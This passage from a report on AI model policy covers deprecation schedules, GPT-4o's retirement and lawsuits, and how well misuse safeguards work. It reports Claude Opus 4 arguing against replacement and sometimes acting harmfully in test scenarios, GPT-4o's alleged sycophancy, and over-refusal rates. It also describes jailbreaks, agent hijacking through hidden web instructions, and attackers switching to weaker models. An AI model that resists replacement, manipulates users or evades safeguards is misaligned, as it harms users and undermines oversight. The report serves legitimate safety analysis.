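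The order also treated use of the model through an API as an export. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought it lacked that power. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

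An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Less than three weeks after issuing it, the department told Anthropic that a license was "no longer required", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The courts may therefore never decide whether the order was lawful.

The order can influence companies without a court ruling. An administration official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release. Mayer Brown reports that on June 26 another developer released its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law setting out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

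Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 93 lets it ask a provider to reduce a model's risks, restrict its availability, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission can first hold talks with the provider and make binding any commitments the provider offers. It can fine a provider that ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

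This procedure gives a provider more opportunity than Anthropic had on June 12 to propose a milder fix, though it could be too slow for an emergency. Providers could also more easily limit an EU withdrawal to the people it covers, because they already estimate their users' locations. In 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the country's data protection authority intervened, but kept it running elsewhere.

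## Retiring old models

Providers usually withdraw a model on a schedule, after a notice period called deprecation. The notice gives customers time to switch, but the old model keeps running after safer ones are available. Claude Fable 5 was an exception, as Anthropic's customers had almost no warning before it went offline in June.

### From notice to shutdown

Suppose the gardening app ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic deprecated that model, recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement, and set a retirement date of November 30. The app kept working for those 61 days while the company behind it tested the new model. Once Sonnet 4.5 was retired, any request to it returned a "not found" error.

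Anthropic emails customers who use a deprecated model through its own API. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* tells customers on cloud platforms to check the retirement dates themselves. Amazon Bedrock and Google set their own schedules for the Claude models they offer, so the same model can retire on different dates on different platforms.

The table compares three providers' terms. Google's terms come from *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), a study of how software developers cope with retirements.

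| Provider | Minimum notice | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialized variants and image models, as little as two weeks for previews | Can give less notice for safety or compliance |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Publishes an earliest retirement date for each active model |
| Google | Two weeks for previews | Publishes an earliest shutdown date for generally available models |

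Anthropic gives short notice before retiring a model, but partly makes up for this by giving earliest retirement dates in advance. A company that builds on Claude Fable 5.2 today can expect to keep it until at least November 9, 2027, though Anthropic calls these dates tentative. Some OpenAI customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown by buying dedicated capacity.

### Why providers retire models

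Providers retire old models mainly because of cost. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in line with the number it offers. Each model needs servers with its weights loaded, and if few people use it, much of that hardware sits idle. Retiring it frees the hardware for a new model.

Old models also need maintenance, because a provider that changes its API or filters has to check that every model still works with them. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives declining use, better reliability and a simpler choice for developers as reasons for past retirements. Both companies add that newer models are safer.

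Providers often remove a model from their app before they remove it from the API. OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT on October 14, 2026, but kept it in the API, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). In the app, OpenAI can move a conversation to a newer model without interrupting the user, but an API customer's software specifies a model by name and fails when that name stops working. OpenAI offers API customers the name chat-latest, which always points to a current ChatGPT model, but its *Changelog* recommends other models for finished products.

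### Older models as weak points

Anthropic gave its 2025 models lighter biology safeguards because tests showed that the models were far from able to help an expert do dangerous research. It is no longer sure of this for its newest models, so it guards them more strictly. A user blocked by the newest models' safeguards can therefore try an older model.

The bird flu researcher in Anthropic's September report used Claude Sonnet 4, then moved to Claude Haiku 4.5 after Anthropic deprecated Sonnet 4. Anthropic judged that the two models gave mainly clerical help with study design and data analysis, far less than a newer model could have given.

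This case is only weak evidence for retiring models sooner. Deprecation made the researcher switch models but didn't stop the work. If Anthropic had also retired Haiku 4.5, the researcher might have moved to another company's model, where Anthropic could not have discovered the project.

The case of Zhipu, one of the Chinese labs behind the distillation campaigns, is more worrying because it involved a stronger model. Zhipu wanted to copy the hacking abilities of leading American models and started with Fable. When Fable's safeguards spoiled the attempt, Zhipu's employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model, specifically because they thought the safeguards were weaker. They used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the other model's answers.

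Anthropic still offers Opus 4.6, and its earliest retirement date is February 5, 2027. But retiring it before Zhipu's campaign would have closed only the less important of the two routes.

### Adding filters instead

A provider can also keep an old model available and put newer filters in front of it. This would have hindered Zhipu without forcing every Opus 4.6 customer to switch. Anthropic has recently added classifiers for explosives and weapons development, and strengthened the ones that detect distillation.

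A strict filter can defeat the purpose of keeping an older model. If Claude Opus 5 had the same broad biology filter as Fable 5, for example, a biologist would get no answer from either. Providers would do better to match each filter to what the model can do, with strict filters on an older model that is still good at hacking and lighter ones on a model that can offer only clerical help.

Filters work best when harmful content involves a recognizable subject. They are less useful against a fault that appears throughout a model's ordinary conversations, such as GPT-4o's tendency to flatter users. OpenAI had already rolled back one update in April 2025 because of this tendency.

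OpenAI tried a partial measure with GPT-4o. In September 2025 it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to a different model partway through, whichever model the user had chosen. This could protect a user in distress while leaving GPT-4o available for other conversations, but many GPT-4o users resented the switching.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it also removed GPT-4o for most users. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. Nairametrics (2026) reported that Sam Altman promised ample notice before any future retirement.

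| Date | What happened to GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| May 13, 2024 | OpenAI releases it |
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 replaces it in ChatGPT, but subscribers get it back within days |
| January 29, 2026 | OpenAI announces its retirement from ChatGPT |
| February 13, 2026 | It leaves ChatGPT for most users |
| February 17, 2026 | The API loses chatgpt-4o-latest, the version that had followed ChatGPT's |
| April 3, 2026 | Business and education customers lose it in custom GPTs, their own tailored versions of ChatGPT |
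| October 23, 2026 | Scheduled shutdown of the oldest API snapshot |
| January 14, 2027 | Scheduled shutdown of the last two snapshots |

Individual subscribers had 15 days' notice, while organizations had 64 days to replace their custom GPTs. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused OpenAI of breaking its promise of ample notice, and 15 days does seem too short to meet it.

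OpenAI (2026) said it had improved the personality of newer models in response to the protests, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people. If the figure covers everyone who uses ChatGPT, it understates the model's popularity, because free users could not choose GPT-4o. If one user in 20 pays, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice, which is still a small minority.

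API customers can still use two snapshots, from August and November 2024. These are older than the version ChatGPT users knew, which OpenAI never released as a dated snapshot. On October 14, OpenAI announced that it would shut both down, giving three months' notice although its policy promises six. A user complained on OpenAI's developer forum that the shutdown came "without required notice".

OpenAI's policy allows a faster timetable for safety or compliance, but OpenAI gave no reason in the notice. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight US states sued the company on the same day. The timing may be a coincidence, since the notice also covers GPT-4.1 and two smaller models.

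### The lawsuits and users' attachment

In November 2025 two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The suits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing them, according to *OpenAIがGPT-4oの迎合性への社内警告を無視して早期公開し自殺や妄想を招いたとして7件の訴訟を起こされた*, an entry in the Japanese incident tracker 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう that cites the Associated Press. The tracker lists the cases as ongoing.

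OpenAI had already acknowledged, in a statement that Willison quotes, that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". This is a good reason to retire the model, but also a reason to do so gently, because a sudden loss may hurt dependent users most.

Two studies examined what the protesters wrote on X. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described relying on it for work. One user called GPT-4o a partner in their creative business. Many objected mainly to losing the choice of which model to use, and Lai argues that this turned private complaints into a collective protest about users' rights.

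Wu's larger study covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages, up to March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or an emotional relationship, 31% its style and the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Lai's sample came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, and both researchers searched for a protest hashtag, so the results don't show how common this attachment is among ChatGPT users.

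Some critics saw the protest itself as a warning. VentureBeat reported that one critic argued GPT-4o had become so good at pleasing people that they now resisted its retirement. That may be true of some users, but people also protest when a company withdraws a tool they need for work. Treating every protest as proof of manipulation would leave users with no way to object.

OpenAI could have closed GPT-4o to new users in August 2025 and given existing users a firm retirement date several months away. Fewer people would have become attached to the model, and those who already were would have had time to adjust.

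### Products that stop working

Kim searched GitHub, a site where developers store code, for changes that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of the changes came after the shutdown date, and the median was 39 days late. Some of the products changed may not have been in use, and developers described only 40% of the late changes as repairs to a live product. Kim's method also misses products that nobody fixed.

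Some failures were hard to notice. One app that identified dog breeds did not show users the error and instead labeled every dog a golden retriever.

Developers were late in switching away from Anthropic's models in 89% of cases, with 60 to 114 days' notice. They were late in only 13% of cases when OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, a set of tools for building chatbots. Kim concludes that longer notice prevents breakages. The evidence for a full year's notice is encouraging, but it rests mainly on the Assistants API, where developers may have planned ahead because they had to rewrite their code. Six months was not reliably enough. With about that much notice, 79% of switches away from OpenAI's o1-mini and 97% of those away from an early GPT-4 image-reading model were late.

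Customers switching to a newer model sometimes have to change more than the model's name in their code. Newer Claude models reject some settings that older ones accepted, such as "temperature", which controls how varied the answers are. Customers who fine-tuned a model have the most work, with a median of 693 added lines of code compared with six for simple products. The fine-tuned version shuts down with the original. From January 6, 2027, OpenAI will not let customers create new fine-tuned models through its self-serve platform.

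Only 8% of the developers who named a replacement moved to another provider. Providers therefore lose few customers when they retire a model, so they have little commercial reason to offer longer notice.

### Research that nobody can repeat

Researchers can't rerun an experiment on a model that is no longer publicly available. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology. Of the 20,575 that used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 71.6% used a version that the provider had since deprecated, and 34.3% used one that it had shut down. Only 14% of mentions of closed models named an exact snapshot, so readers often can't tell which version produced a result.

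*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) found that ten of the fifteen models in its own experiments had become unavailable within about three months. OpenAI also plans to shut down GPT-4o mini, which Wu used to classify the posts, on January 14.

After a provider retires a model, researchers can still test an earlier study's findings on a newer one. But if they get a different result, they can't tell whether the original study was wrong or the models differ. Retirement also affects safety research, since outsiders may want to check a provider's claim that a new model behaves better than an old one. Researchers can avoid the problem by using downloadable models, but then they can't study the hosted models that most people use. Providers could help by giving researchers limited access to retired models.

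### Preserving weights and interviewing models

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) adds two less familiar concerns. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, and when a scenario left it no ethical way to prevent this, it sometimes took harmful actions. Anthropic also considers it possible, though speculative, that models have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

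Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, it will also interview the model about its development and use, and record any preferences about future models, though it doesn't promise to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement but asked for more support for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then published a guide for these users.

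Keeping a retired model's weights costs little and makes it possible to bring the model back later, but customers and researchers can't use it in the meantime. Anthropic acknowledges that a model's answers in the interviews can depend on the context and on whether the model trusts the company, so they are weak evidence of what a model wants, if it wants anything. Anthropic's announcement also presents no test of whether these promises make models less likely to resist replacement.

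Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on January 5, 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users of the Claude app can still choose the model, and API customers can request access. In its interview, Opus 3 expressed interest in sharing its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter and planned to publish its essays weekly for at least three months. Staff review the essays before posting them but don't edit them.

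Anthropic chose to keep Opus 3 available because users and researchers found its character unusually interesting, and it has not promised to do the same for other models. Opus 3 dates from March 2024, so keeping it available probably adds much less risk than keeping a recent model that is good at hacking.

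## Judging how much protection these measures give

Providers can count the accounts they ban, the requests they block and the models they retire. They can only estimate how much harm these measures prevent, because nobody can observe directly what would have happened without them.

### What counts as protection

A safeguard succeeds most clearly when an attacker gives up. It also helps if it delays an attack until defenders are ready, or makes the attack require more money, time or skill. Some attackers respond by switching to another company's model or a downloadable one, which is called displacement. The public gains little from displacement unless the substitute is less useful for the attack.

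Suppose 100 people want a hosted model to write phishing messages and build fake login pages, and 40 of them would succeed if it had no safeguards. The provider then adds filters and starts banning accounts.

| What they do next | People | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Give up | 70 | 0 |
| Keep trying on the hosted model | 10 | 3 |
| Switch to a downloadable model | 20 | 5 |

Successful attacks on the provider's own service fall from 40 to 3, a drop of more than 90%. The total, which includes attacks by people who switched elsewhere, falls from 40 to 8, a drop of 80%. The provider can't see the difference because it has no logs of what those people did after they switched.

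Counts of bans and blocked prompts are even less informative. A rise in bans, like Anthropic's in early 2026, doesn't necessarily mean the provider is stopping more misuse. If someone rewords a forbidden request 200 times and gets an answer on the next try, the provider has blocked 200 prompts without preventing the misuse. A safeguard so strong that nobody bothered to attack it would block almost no harmful prompts.

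Delay is easier to estimate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) expects that companies will struggle to safeguard every model with a dangerous ability, because such models quickly become cheaper to build. But AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* argues that strong defenses on the best models can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about an ability that attackers can't yet easily use.

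For hacking, the gap between hosted and downloadable models roughly limits this period. In 2026 AISI found that two downloadable Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Even perfect safeguards on the leading hosted models would therefore keep a given level of hacking ability from attackers for only about half a year. The delay helps only if defenders use it, as Project Glasswing's partners did when they searched their software for flaws.

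### How long a jailbreak takes

AISI's staff test safeguards by posing as attackers. They look for a universal jailbreak that reliably gets answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. By December 2025 they had found one in every system they had tested.

The time this took varied enormously. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, gives several comparisons.

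| Comparison | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes for the older, more than 7 hours for the newer |
| Recent models from different providers, biological misuse | About 30 minutes to 5 hours |
| One model, different kinds of harm | About 5 hours for biological misuse, 10 minutes for other harms |

The increase from ten minutes to seven hours is real progress. AISI broke the older model with an attack that was already public, but had to invent a new one for the newer model. Davies credits the companies' investment in classifiers and extra training, because more capable models were not much harder to break. In a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, models' scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack.

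The last row of the table matters most to anyone worried about fraud or harassment. A provider can truthfully report that experts needed hours to break its biology safeguards, even if the same experts could get other forbidden answers in minutes. Some of this gap reflects providers' priorities, but AISI adds that subjects with few harmless uses may also be easier to protect.

Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough metric". AISI's testers are unusually skilled, and the companies sometimes give them special access. For example, when AISI tested the biology safeguards on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI provided versions of the models without trained refusals, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. A novice without that skill or access would probably need far longer than seven hours.

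But attackers can share the jailbreaks they find. If 100 people use one that took seven hours to develop, the work comes to about four minutes per person. Attackers can also automate the search. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak may then matter less than how many attempts a provider allows before it bans an account, and how quickly it fixes the jailbreaks people find.

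### Tests by the US government and others

CAISI, the US government center that tested Fable 5's safeguards, has also tested other hosted systems. In 2025 it found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a web browser for a user. Under certain conditions, the flaws let an attacker take control of the user's session and impersonate the user. CAISI combined these flaws with agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email to redirect an agent that reads it. According to Burges Salmon, the combined attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day.

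This test concerned attacks on users rather than misuse by them, but the quick repair shows a real advantage of hosting.

OpenAI describes its agreements with CAISI and AISI as voluntary. A company with weak safeguards could decline such an agreement, so the published results may make the industry's safeguards look stronger than they are.

There is less evidence about Chinese providers. CAISI found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to agent hijacking than leading American ones. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, says CAISI evaluated more Chinese open-weight models in 2026, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. But a test of a downloadable model measures only the model's own resistance, not how well DeepSeek filters requests or bans users on the service it hosts.

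Results from different testers are also hard to compare. MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, proposes a measure called the Resilience Gap. Testers score a system's answers to ordinary prompts, then apply known jailbreaks and score the new answers in the same way. If a system answers safely 98% of the time without jailbreaks and 80% with them, the gap is 18 percentage points. Anyone can repeat the test, but it uses only public attacks, which providers can study in advance. A small gap is therefore weaker evidence of protection than resisting testers who invent new attacks.

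### The tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to make Astra do something that OpenAI's policies block, without making the model much less capable. The testers could see which safeguard layer had blocked each attempt, which let them look for weaknesses more systematically than an ordinary user could.

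This is a better test than one through the public app, but it doesn't show that Astra had no serious jailbreaks. OpenAI's automated searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attacks on software, and OpenAI then added protections against them. The searches used information the outside companies didn't have, including Astra's written reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies.

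The nonprofit SecureBio tested Astra's biology safeguards using requests that it thought a model should refuse and others that it considered harmless.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused requests it should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Answered harmless requests | 99% | 95.3% |

Astra missed about half as many of the requests it should have refused, but it refused nearly five times as many harmless ones. Suppose biologists send 10,000 similar requests, ten of them dangerous. At these rates, Astra would stop about eight of the ten instead of seven, and would refuse about 470 harmless requests instead of 100. That may be worthwhile if the extra request it stops is serious enough, though SecureBio has noted that the answers a model does give vary in how risky they are.

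On OpenAI's own set of severe biology prompts, Astra responded safely 99.8% of the time. The two tests used different prompts, so the figures don't contradict each other. But someone who saw only OpenAI's figure would think the protection was much stronger than someone who saw only SecureBio's would.

### Where attackers go instead

An attacker blocked by one provider can often try another. The biologists who hid their chikungunya work from Anthropic used a competitor's model for questions that Claude would refuse, and OpenAI has also found offenders who use several companies' models. A provider may therefore count a ban as a success even though the attacker's project continues elsewhere.

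On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC said AI was making attacks faster and cheaper, and attributed this largely to widely available hacking software, originally built for security testing, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

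A provider's safeguards don't affect an attacker who runs an open model. Someone who buys access from a reseller is still using a hosted model but has got past the provider's identity checks. Better checks and monitoring could stop some of these customers, although they might then switch to open models.

The NCSC also said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and gaining no abilities that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. Even perfect safeguards on the most advanced hosted models would probably not have prevented many of these attacks, because a cheaper model was good enough. Such safeguards could still matter for harder tasks, such as finding new flaws in well-protected software.

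Published cases can't show what share of misuse happens on hosted models. Nearly all the cases in OpenAI's and Anthropic's threat reports involve hosted models, but these companies can monitor only the models they host. Suppose criminals carry out 500 attacks with hosted models and 500 with downloaded ones. If providers notice 20% of the attacks with hosted models and outsiders notice 1% of those with downloaded models, the public learns of 100 hosted cases and five others. Hosted models would then account for about 95% of known misuse but only half of actual misuse.

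Evidence from victims can reduce this bias, because investigators sometimes recover an attacker's tools from a breached network. The NCSC's warning is valuable because it draws on incidents that organizations reported rather than on one provider's logs.

### Grok before and after its restrictions

Outsiders usually can't count a hosted model's outputs. xAI's chatbot Grok was an exception because its account on the social network X publicly posted the images it made for users.

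In December 2025, users increasingly asked Grok to undress people in photographs. On December 31, Elon Musk, who owned both xAI and X, shared an image that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok generated more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine, according to a news article in the records of the US House of Representatives (2026).

The European nonprofit AI Forensics collected 20,000 images generated by Grok without selecting for any particular content. Its *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) describes what it found before and after X imposed restrictions.

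| Date | Restriction or finding |
|---|---|
| December 25 – January 1 | 53% of sampled images show people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people are women |
| January 9 | X limits image generation and editing to paying subscribers |
| January 13–14 | The share in minimal attire is below 10% |
| January 15 | X says it has stopped Grok's account from creating intimate images of people |
| January 20 | Users can still generate sexualized images with Grok |

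Before the restrictions, users could simply ask, without needing a jailbreak, so even basic safeguards could make a large difference. The fall from about half to under a tenth is some of the best public evidence that a provider can quickly reduce casual misuse.

It is harder to tell which restriction worked. Verified users had made only 22% of the images before January 9, so limiting the feature to subscribers shut out the accounts that had made most of them. But paying for an account doesn't make someone less likely to request an abusive image, and AI Forensics complained that X had "monetized the restriction". The fall in the share of revealing images suggests X had also begun filtering by January 13. Bad publicity and Musk's threat of consequences for people who made illegal images may have contributed too.

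According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, used a random sample of 20,000 images to estimate how many of Grok's images were sexualized. It estimated about 3 million of the 4.6 million made between December 29 and January 9, including about 23,000 of children. The estimate for children is less certain because it implies only about 100 such images in the sample. The overall share of about 65% is higher than AI Forensics' 53%, but the two groups studied different dates and categories.

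Some of the misuse could also move to xAI's other products. Engadget reported that the separate Grok app still undressed real people after X restricted the feature, and AI Forensics found explicit material made with Grok outside X. The company controlled all these products and could have restricted them together. AI Forensics points out that the EU's Digital Services Act covered X but not Grok's own website and apps, which gave the company less legal reason to restrict them too.

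*Grok'd*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), found that a few prolific accounts had posted a substantial part of the abuse, so banning them early might have helped considerably. It also observes that ChatGPT and Google's image generator Nano Banana, which had basic safeguards, saw far less visible abuse. That difference may partly reflect where the images appeared, because Grok published its images automatically while most ChatGPT images stay in private conversations.

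Regulators responded within weeks. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened an investigation on January 12. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced another on January 26, into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok. Final findings take longer, and Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation in October. Its warning to X that month, described in The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), concerned illegal hate and terrorist content. The nonprofits' counts are more useful for judging the effect of the January restrictions than the fact that regulators opened investigations.

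### Casual and determined attackers

The evidence may show that safeguards stop most casual misuse and make experts work harder. A more skeptical reading is that providers publicize their successes while determined attackers come back. Both readings can be right, because the first is mostly about casual misusers and the second is about determined attackers.

The Grok case supports the optimistic reading for people who give up when a simple request fails. But it is only one case, and it involves a kind of misuse that is unusually easy to recognize. Someone who asks a model to polish a fraudulent email is harder to distinguish from an ordinary office worker.

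AISI's tests show that the best biology safeguards add work for experts trying to bypass them. At $200 an hour, seven hours of an expert's time costs $1,400, compared with about $33 for ten minutes. The higher cost could deter someone acting alone, especially if they would also have to acquire the expert's skills, but it would matter little to a government or a large company. Davies adds that attackers have developed more sophisticated methods whenever defenders have made progress.

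The skeptics' case is stronger for well-funded organizations. Alibaba and the developer behind the chikungunya project both returned soon after Anthropic banned their accounts. These groups had money, staff, and access to relay services.

Providers sometimes publish cases that reflect poorly on their safeguards, as Anthropic did when it disclosed the Russian espionage group's use of Claude. But they can disclose only the misuse they notice.

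The evidence is weakest for moderately skilled criminals. They are persistent enough to try several models, but most lack the resources for a long campaign against the best safeguards. The NCSC's report suggests that many of them now have cheap alternatives, so hosted safeguards may be becoming less effective against this group.

### A checklist for providers' claims

A provider might announce that its safeguards block 99% of attacks. The table lists questions a customer, journalist or regulator could ask about that claim, and uses GPT-6 Astra to show how the answers can change what the 99% figure means.

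| Question | Why it matters | Example from GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| What is the percentage of? | Blocking 99% of old, known jailbreaks is easier than blocking 99% of new ones | OpenAI's refusal rates come from deliberately difficult prompts, not a sample of ordinary traffic |
| Who ran the test and set the rules? | A provider can choose a test that it expects to pass | Outside companies searched for jailbreaks, using OpenAI's criteria |
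| How quickly does the provider detect misuse? | An attacker may finish before a ban | The monitor for unauthorized actions runs alongside the agent, so harm can occur before it intervenes |
| How many harmless requests does it block? | Blocking everything would stop every attack | It refused 4.7% of SecureBio's harmless requests |
| Does it cover zero data retention (ZDR) and cloud traffic? | Attackers can choose the least protected route | The monitor for unauthorized actions doesn't cover one of OpenAI's APIs |
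| Do older and smaller models have the same protection? | Attackers can switch models | GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, refused fewer jailbreaks |

The monitor in the table looks for an agent that exceeds its user's instructions, such as by deleting data without permission. OpenAI's separate misuse monitor scans all conversations. For some requests in another API, the monitor in the table can send an alert but can't connect the agent's actions into one record or pause the conversation automatically. For ZDR customers, OpenAI can't always explain in detail why it stopped a task. OpenAI does monitor Astra, but the protection depends on how a customer connects to the model.

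If a cloud company runs the servers and the monitoring, a test of the developer's own app doesn't show how quickly the cloud company would detect an attack. The provider should report separate results for each way of accessing the model, or at least say which ones it tested.

The answer to the last question can change a result greatly. On OpenAI's high-risk biology jailbreaks, Astra refused 97.3% of attempts and Luna refused 73.8%, so about ten times as many got past Luna. The older GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8%. That comparison exaggerates Sol's weakness, because OpenAI chose prompts designed to defeat its earlier models and tested each model without the classifiers that protect it in normal use.
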